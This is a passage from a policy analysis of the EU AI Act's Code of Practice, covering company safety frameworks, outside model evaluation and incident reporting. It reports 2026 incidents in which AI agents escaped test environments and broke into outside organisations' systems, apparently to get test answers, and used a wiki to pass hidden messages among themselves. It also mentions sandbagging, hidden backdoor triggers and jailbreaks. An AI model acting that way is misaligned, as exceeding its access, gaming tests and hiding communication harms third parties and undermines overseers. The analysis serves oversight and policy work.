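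In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how far such documents already matched the Code. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model), for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

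This suggests that most of the draft included things some companies had already said they did. A measure with precedent at five companies could still be new to most of those examined, so the Code may require more of companies with weaker policies. A relevant passage also shows only what a company wrote. Stelling and colleagues did not assess legal compliance, and the chairs changed several measures before publishing the final text.

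The leading companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. In 2025 Anthropic used "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels" and OpenAI sorted capabilities into "High" and "Critical", according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*. It found that the three policies had a similar basic structure. Measure 4.1 allows all three systems because the chairs had dropped the plan for a common scale.

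### METR's model framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much a provider has to add to the Code to get a usable policy. It is a template for an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. According to a note in the August 2025 version, the template's risk tiers and safeguards are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice" and developers are free to choose others.

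Its cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. To make this measurable, METR sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its parameters to SL3, the level of security in the RAND report that the chairs dropped from the final Code. Before giving outsiders access, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the advanced hacking capabilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

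Another developer could replace eight hours with two or forty, and its tier would be just as measurable. The eight-hour figure also needs updating as models improve. Once a company's model reaches that tier, Measure 4.1 requires the company to add a higher one.

Some dangers are harder to turn into a test score. METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons covers help that would make non-experts much more likely to cause over 100 deaths. Nobody can test that directly, so the template compares a new model's scores with those of three models whose developers had already adopted extra precautions. A company using this method would rely partly on its competitors' judgement. For harmful manipulation, the template has a placeholder where the developer should define a measurable tier.

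The template is stricter than the Code on safeguards. At the biological tier, the company must verify that thousands of hours of simulated attacks cannot produce a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the model's safeguards on many different requests. Under the Code, safeguards need only be "sufficiently robust", and providers choose among examples such as filtering the model's answers or limiting who can use it.

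In November 2025, METR revised the template to include SB 53 and added a key showing which passages come from the Code, which come from the California law, and which are additions such as example methods and best practices. METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A provider could therefore follow a careful template based on the Code, with every required heading, and still fall short of Commitment 1.

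### Independent ratings and changes in 2026

Outside raters have started to use the Code as a benchmark, including for companies that have not signed it. In a November 2025 document on risk governance, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the policies of companies such as Meta and xAI with Measures 4.2, 8.1 and 8.2.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of experts grades nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks, using a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The panel uses public data and information that the companies provide, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. For their safety frameworks, one company received a B-, three received grades between C- and C+, and five received a D or lower, including two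 Fs.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The scores also reflect the panel's views about what companies should do, which may be more than the law requires.

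Companies that signed the Code did not always rank above those that didn't. Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth, ahead of xAI and Mistral AI, which signed the safety chapter. This is weak evidence about the Code's effect, because the ranking covers only nine companies and the overall score includes many other subjects. But it suggests that a signature is a poor guide to the quality of a company's safety work.

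The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A company can weaken a commitment without changing the threshold itself. For example, it might keep the same test score as a warning level but replace a promise to pause with a promise to consider more safeguards.

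Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, so Measure 4.2 still forbids them from proceeding with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but it does not require them to keep a particular pledge to pause. If they can justify why other safeguards make the risk acceptable, they can remove the pledge from their frameworks, record the reason in the changelog and give the AI Office the new version.

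## Testing the rules on outside evaluation of models

A provider sets its own risk tiers and runs most of the tests that show whether a model has reached them. Outside evaluation can give the AI Office evidence from people with less stake in the result. The Code requires outside evaluation, which risk-management standards rarely include.

### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a provider to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. These evaluations are part of the full risk assessment that the provider must complete before placing the model on the market, but they need not come before the provider's own staff start using the model.

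Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. Those who need trade secrets for their work must agree to protect them. Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" evaluators as those who do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in management, and who are free from its control in reaching their conclusions. The definition does not clearly rule out payment by the provider. An evaluator that earns 2% of its income from a provider is probably independent and one that earns 80% probably isn't, but the Code sets no limit.

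The provider selects the evaluator. The Code has no list of approved evaluators, and the AI Office does not have to agree to the choice. The provider must explain in its Model Report how the evaluator meets the criteria, what access and resources the evaluator had, and whether the findings influenced the decision to release the model. It must also include any available reports from its evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

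An evaluator cannot block a release. A provider can dispute a worrying result and proceed if it can still justify its view that the risk is acceptable.

Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators must receive:

- adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards;
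- information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data and earlier test results;
- time to design, run, correct and analyse their tests;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

Access to a version with few safeguards matters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests may hide what it can do. Someone who later gets around the refusals could use abilities that the evaluators never saw.

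The only number in this list is "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, which Appendix 3.4 gives as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. A provider that allows five days does not automatically breach the Code, but it would have to defend that period as adequate.

### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires the provider to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, that version's chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must also publish its criteria for assessing applications. Researchers the provider would not have hired can therefore apply, but the provider still decides whom to accept.

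The provider must not retaliate against these evaluators, such as by suing them or closing their accounts, for testing the model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

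Under that procedure, the provider may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent protection for evaluators who test a model before release. Their right to publish may depend on their contracts, even though their findings could be more useful at that stage.

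### The exemption for similar models

A provider does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is a "similarly safe or safer model". Under Appendix 2, it must compare the model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have its Model Report. The provider must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, so it will usually choose one of its own.

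The new model must then meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must be no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that the provider could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

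The table compares two successors to a reference model using invented scores for hacking ability. In this example, repeated runs of the same test vary by about one percentage point.

| Test | Reference model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| Writing code to exploit a flaw | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Breaking into a simulated network | 18% | 19% | 26% |
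| Average | 30.3% | 30.3% | 30.0% |
| Excused from outside cyber evaluation? | Not applicable | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | No |

Successor A's extra point on the network test is within the margin of error. Successor B has the lowest average, but it scores eight points higher than the reference model on the most realistic test. The provider could disregard a minor increase that did not materially increase the risk, but it would struggle to argue that an eight-point increase qualifies.

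Even Successor A could lose its exemption if the provider gave it a tool for running attacks without supervision. The exemption would also cover only cyber offence, so the provider would need separate comparisons for biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 less capable overall than its earlier Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Opus 4.7 scored higher on one of two tests that simulated political influence campaigns. Even if Mythos Preview qualified as a reference model, Anthropic would have had difficulty using it to claim the exemption for manipulation.

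The provider chooses the benchmarks and could abuse this by picking easy ones. If the reference model already scores 98% on an easy test, a much more capable successor might score 98% too. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement error and benchmarks that are at least state-of-the-art.

The rules may also miss a series of small increases. If each excused model could serve as the reference for the next, ten releases could raise a score from 18% to 28%, one point at a time, without any outside evaluation. It is unclear whether the Code allows this. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably has not.

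To claim the exemption, the provider must show in its Model Report how each model meets its criteria. An exempt provider also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests it is dangerous, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. The newer model could remain on the market during that time.

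### The exemption when no evaluator is available

A provider can also proceed without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. A provider that holds such a call and then allows 20 business days for testing needs to open the call at least eight weeks before release.

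The provider must explain in the Model Report how it met these conditions, and must take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much the missing evaluation should affect that decision. Provider B in the earlier example, whose model scored 50% against a cyber tier of 80%, could widen its safety margin from 10 to 15 percentage points and still release the model, because it would not have to act until the model scored 65%.

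The Code also does not set terms for the search for outside evaluators. A provider could make its offer unattractive through low pay or strict confidentiality, then report that no suitable evaluator had accepted. The AI Office could challenge that report, but perhaps only after the model's release.

The table applies the five-question test to these rules, again leaving out the consequences of a breach.

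| Rule | Who sets the threshold? | Could opposites both comply? | Can an outsider check it? | What exceptions apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | The Code on whether to test, the provider on how much | Not on whether to test | Yes, by the AI Office | Similar models; no qualified evaluator | Specific measure with open-ended content |
| Time for evaluators (Appendix 3.4) | The provider, with 20 business days as a guide | Yes | Length, yes; adequacy, only by judgement | None | Open-ended rule |
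| Free access after release (Measure 3.5) | The Code on the versions, the provider on how many evaluators | Not on whether to give access | Yes, by applicants and the AI Office | Similar models | Specific measure with open-ended content |
| No retaliation (Measure 3.5) | The Code | No | Yes, by the evaluator | Misconduct by the evaluator | Specific measure |
| Limit on delaying publication (Measure 3.5) | The Code: 30 business days | No | Yes, by the evaluator | Exceptional need | Specific measure |

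### What adequate access could mean

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the Code's access requirements more concrete. They reviewed public evaluation reports, the access companies had previously offered, existing standards and research on models with public parameters, and consulted experts. They classified access by what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have.

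The proposal has three levels of access for outside evaluators. At level 1, evaluators can question the model, read its chain of thought and use versions without safeguards. They also receive basic information, such as the system prompt and the dangerous topics included in the training data. At level 2, they can retrain the model on their own data, see how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text, and read detailed descriptions of the company's own tests. At level 3, they can inspect and change the model's internal calculations and read the company's full test reports.

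Questioning a model may not be enough to reveal a rare dangerous answer. Suppose a model gives such an answer to a particular question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities may be able to estimate the danger from far fewer attempts.

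Retraining a model can also bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and inspecting its internal calculations may show whether it is deliberately underperforming. More information cannot fully replace the access these tests require. For example, evaluators who have the whole training dataset may still be unable to find a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour by asking the model questions.

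Deeper access creates security risks and practical problems for the company. Evaluators could use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and a leak could help attackers get past its safeguards. Longer evaluations take up staff time and may delay a release, or the company may keep changing the model, leaving evaluators to test an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can reduce the security risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting evaluators' permissions and using confidentiality agreements.

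They found that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less for their evaluations. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried level 3 access on a model with private parameters. Level 2 seems more achievable, because companies had previously offered outsiders several of its main elements, including custom retraining and access to probabilities.

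Charnock and colleagues connect their levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate": level 1 is best practice, level 2 the state of the art and level 3 more innovative methods. They are less convincing on time, because they describe 20 business days as a requirement and include it in level 1, while the Code gives it only as an example. The Code also defines best practice as what providers accept, and they name no company that had allowed evaluators that long. But their evidence comes only from public documents, so some evaluators may have had more time or access than it suggests.

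### What companies did in 2026

The Future of Life Institute collected more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026, for its July 2026 index. Its survey of the nine companies included new questions about their financial and management ties to evaluators. Five companies replied, and the institute could not independently verify their answers.

Four companies reported outside tests of their flagship models. In the table, "government institutes" means the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

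| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evaluators | UK government institute | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, both government institutes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others |
| Risks tested | Cyber offence, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | All four named in the Code | Biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control |
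| Fullest access | Unreleased versions, with chain of thought | Version without safety training or filters, with chain of thought | Version without the relevant safety filters | Version without safety training or filters |
| Longest continuous access | Not disclosed | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not disclosed |
| Publication of results | By evaluators, after company review | By evaluators, with company approval for tests before release | Summary by the company | Not disclosed |

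Only Google reported outside tests for all four risks that the Code names. The other companies listed no outside tests for manipulation. Meta has not signed the Code, but Anthropic and OpenAI have, so they would need an exemption for any systemic risk that no outsider tested for. Whether they claimed one is not public.

The longest periods that OpenAI and Google reported amount to 10 to 15 business days, still less than the Code's example. OpenAI, Google and Meta also limited how many queries evaluators could send, although the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers.

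OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished when many teams inside the company were already using the model, while Meta's finished before broad internal use. Both approaches appear compatible with Appendix 3.5, but later tests give less protection against harm a model could cause inside the company.

Independence is harder to assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline, and Google also pays for evaluations. Both companies say payment does not depend on the results. OpenAI reported no financial ties with METR or the government institutes, but did not say the same of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. The index's reviewers thought payment limited evaluators' independence. Apollo Research worked for three of the four companies, which may make it less dependent on any one of them but gives it reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

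Freedom to publish also varied. OpenAI's evaluators can publish independent tests of the released model without permission, but they need approval to publish pre-release results. METR published earlier work for OpenAI after a company review and wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions. In 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in GPT-5.5, but it required participants to keep their findings confidential. Under Measure 3.5, by contrast, researchers must normally be free to publish within six weeks.

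The remaining five companies gave little or no evidence of outside testing. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had commissioned none. The index found no public mention of such tests for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral AI, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 did not specify any. This does not prove that xAI or Mistral breached the Code, because they could have qualified for an exemption or reported tests only to the AI Office.

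The reviewers also looked for independent checks of the companies' own safety evaluations, in which an outsider verifies the reported results and judges whether the tests were good enough, rather than retesting the model. They found no mention of such checks for any of the nine flagship models in the index.

### Illinois's compliance audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

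Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law does not require the auditor to test models, so the description of the duty as audits "of frontier AI models" in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) could mislead readers into thinking that an auditor certifies each model as safe.

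A compliance audit and a model evaluation can find different problems:

| Problem | Outside evaluation | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed | Could find it | Would probably miss it |
| The company skipped a test that its framework promises | Would probably miss it | Should find it |
| The company released the model with weaker safeguards than it described | Could find it with access after release | Should find it |
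| The company's risk threshold is too high | Could provide evidence of the danger | Might not treat it as a breach |

If a company's framework promises rigorous tests, an auditor may have to judge whether they were rigorous. Illinois therefore requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, according to the Future of Life Institute. But if the framework promises only a basic test, the company can run that test, miss a serious danger and still pass its audit.

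Illinois's rules on independence are clearer than the Code's. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the outcome. As under the Code, the developer chooses who examines it.

The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published. Its report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain the method and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Code has no similar deadline for publishing outside evaluators' reports.

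SB 315 has separate rules for model evaluations. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must cover its approach to third-party evaluations. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report on the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. California and New York require the same disclosure. None of the three laws appears to require developers to use outside evaluators, whereas signatories to the Code must use them unless they qualify for an exemption.

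The two kinds of examination also need different skills. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill, told Rewind 93.5 that lawmakers kept the audit requirement partly because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Accounting firms already know how to check records and internal controls, but few are likely to have experts who can test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Specialist evaluators already lack capacity. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to evaluate the model directly, partly for lack of staff and time.

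## Testing the rules on incident reporting

Outside evaluators look for dangers before they cause harm, and the AI Office learns about dangers that everyone missed from incident reports. Commitment 9 of the Code covers these reports and sets exact deadlines for them, unlike the general risk-management standards.

### Deadlines and contents

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for a provider's first report depends on the harm to which its model directly or indirectly led.

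| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cybersecurity breach. One likely reason is that a breach may still be spreading, so an early warning can limit the damage. Weekends appear to count, because the measure refers to "days" while other parts of the Code refer to "business days".

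The first report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It must contain, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's part in the incident;
- what the provider has done or intends to do in response, if anything;
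- what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything.

If the provider does not yet know something on this list, it must say so in the report. It therefore cannot easily use an unfinished investigation to justify missing the deadline.

Later reports must add a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. They must also describe related patterns the provider found while monitoring the model. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

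The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form's fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires.

The Code is also meant to make companies less afraid to report. In recital (j), signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital does not provide immunity, so a report could still lead the AI Office to investigate.

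### An illustrative timeline

Suppose a provider learns on 3 March 2027 that its model played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach. It files its first report on the last permitted day and resolves the incident on 20 May. The table also includes the American deadlines, which apply only if the breach meets a stricter definition.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | Nothing yet, but the clock starts |
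| 6 March | Report under New York's RAISE Act (72 hours), if it applies |
| 8 March | First report under the Code (5 days) |
| 18 March | Report under California's SB 53 (15 days), if it applies |
| 5 April | First update under the Code |
| 3 May | Second update under the Code |
| 19 July | Final report under the Code (60 days after resolution) |

If the provider writes its final report on 19 July 2027, it must keep that document until at least 19 July 2032.

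Both American laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that they and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. The definition has four categories, and three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

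If the breach exposed customer records but injured nobody, the provider would probably have to report it only under the Code. If the provider had lost control of the model and the breach had injured a hospital patient, the provider would probably have to report it under all three sets of rules. New York has the shortest deadline for this kind of breach, but its law covers far fewer breaches than the Code does.

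The American reports also contain less. Arnold and Llerena describe them as little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. In California they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that this is not the same as telling the public. The Code does not require providers to publish their reports either.

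### Where judgement remains

The deadlines are exact, but they apply only to a "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Cybersecurity breaches are not on that list. The Code adds them in Measure 9.3, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation. A provider could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the four harms. The AI Office could reply that a separate five-day deadline would then serve little purpose, and that under recital (i) the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

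Providers of general-purpose AI models have an official form for reporting incidents, but official guidance does not settle which incidents they should report. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves aside the duty on providers of general-purpose models.

The reporting period starts when a provider becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A provider must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for proof. But the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. If an engineer recognises the problem on a Saturday and a manager confirms it the following Wednesday, a five-day deadline could fall on that Thursday or on the Monday after.

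Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline. Providers must consider them when identifying risks and reviewing their safety frameworks, and must mention a near miss in later reports if it appears connected to a serious incident. If a model escapes a test environment and its provider stops it before it reaches anyone else's systems, the provider may therefore have nothing to report.

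*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm. A near miss can reveal as much about a company's safeguards as an accident does. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting duties should depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They want companies to report unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards even when no one was hurt. Because a broad duty could discourage companies from looking for problems, Arnold and Llerena also want minimum requirements for risk assessments.

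Providers may miss the deadline for the first report in "exceptional circumstances", but the Code gives no examples and no replacement deadline. A provider would have a good case if an attack had disabled its communications, but not if it simply wanted another week for legal review.

The Code also does not define when an incident counts as resolved. A provider that declares an incident resolved early can stop sending updates, but it must then finish its final report sooner. This gives the provider less reason to manipulate the date.

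The table applies the five-question test to Commitment 9, leaving out the consequences of a breach, which are the same as for the Code's other rules.

| Rule | Who sets the threshold? | Could opposites both comply? | Can an outsider check it? | What exceptions apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for incidents (9.1) | The Code names sources to review, the provider decides how thoroughly | Yes, on thoroughness | Only with access to records | None | Process requirement |
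| First report (9.3) | The Code: 2 to 15 days | Not on the deadline, but possibly on what is serious | Yes, if the AI Office learns of the incident | Exceptional circumstances | Specific measure with an open-ended trigger |
| Updates (9.3) | The Code: four weeks | No | Yes, by the AI Office | None | Specific measure |
| Final report (9.3) | The Code: 60 days after resolution | Not on the deadline, but possibly on the date of resolution | Yes, by the AI Office | None | Specific measure |
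| Keeping records (9.4) | The Code: five years | No | Yes, with access to records | Other EU law | Specific measure |

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments during security tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. Both companies have signed the Code, so these cases are an early test of its reporting rules.

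Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose an incident. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

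OpenAI formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed an equivalent report, though both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents.

Two earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. In one, agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to each other. In the other, in May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers revealed both incidents and claimed that the agents at RubyGems had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

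A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems. Accounts differ on whether it reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that on 7 September the Commission confirmed it had received a report on that incident but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. In confirming a report, the spokesperson may have been referring to the one on Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the same official's comments on the wiki but mentions "an incident report from OpenAI" without saying which incident it covered.

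Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and the Code's text gives that interpretation some support in the case of the wiki. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the incident fits neither the category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. Unintended behavior by thousands of agents may be important evidence about loss of control, one of the four risks that every provider must assess, but the Code sets no clear deadline for reporting it if it causes no serious harm.

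OpenAI has started to fill that gap itself. In mid-September it announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster and disclosed further cases. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, it can decide which events are important enough to report.

Both incidents also expose a weakness in any deadline that runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, because the deadline does not start if the provider fails to notice what its models are doing. Measure 9.1 helps somewhat by requiring providers to review media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A provider could not credibly claim to be unaware of findings that outside researchers had published, but these reviews only help once someone else has discovered the incident.

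### When OpenAI became aware

The Hugging Face case shows how much the reporting rules depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents moving around the company's network. Staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, and the breach of Hugging Face followed.

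| Possible start of the clock | What OpenAI knew | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models were reaching the internet from a closed test environment | By early June |
| 27 June | Agents were moving around OpenAI's network | 2 July |
| 21 July at the latest | Its models had entered Hugging Face's systems | 26 July at the latest |

The third row is the easiest to defend for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could not have been aware in June of a breach that had not yet happened. The earlier dates depend on treating the escape, or the agents' movement inside OpenAI's network, as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right. This interpretation is possible because Measure 9.3 does not require an outside victim. But a company could reasonably have seen the first signs as a fault in its test environment.

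In its technical report on the breach, published on 26 August, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This admission concerns its safety work, not a legal deadline. But if those signals were only near misses, the Code did not entitle the AI Office to a prompt report when a warning might have prevented the breach.

California's law was already in force, but it did not clearly require a report either. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are more cautious. They write that three of the law's four categories do not apply because the breach caused no injury or catastrophic damage. In the fourth, the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability and, as far as they know, did not anticipate an attack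 on a real company. They consider it harder to show that the breach demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that, under definitions like this one, a company may need to investigate whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour reveals about future risks, before it knows whether it has to report. But one purpose of reporting is to start such an investigation. The Code largely avoids this problem for the harms it lists, because a reasonable suspicion is enough and the first report can be incomplete.

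### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how these rules apply to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since it identified the main cause as an internal research model that it had never released.

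The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released in Europe. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test, but that probably does not make it a separate, unreleased model, because the Code's glossary generally treats versions of a model as one model, including those with few or no safeguards. This is a good argument for requiring a report on the Hugging Face breach, but it would not apply if every model involved were unreleased.

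Another argument is that a test stops being closed research once the model reaches other people's systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models inside. A court might still decide that a research exemption should not cover harm to outsiders, though the Act's wording does not clearly lead to that result.

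Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that companies may not have to report future ones. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones most of the time, and note that companies may run the internal models with fewer safeguards. The duty to report could therefore be weakest for the most dangerous models.

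Signing the Code may not close the gap. Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under recital (a) includes development before release. A signatory that failed to report an incident that occurred during testing would arguably break its commitment. But if the Act exempts the test, there may be no legal duty for the Commission to enforce, however precise the Code's deadline. According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating.

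### The Commission's inquiries

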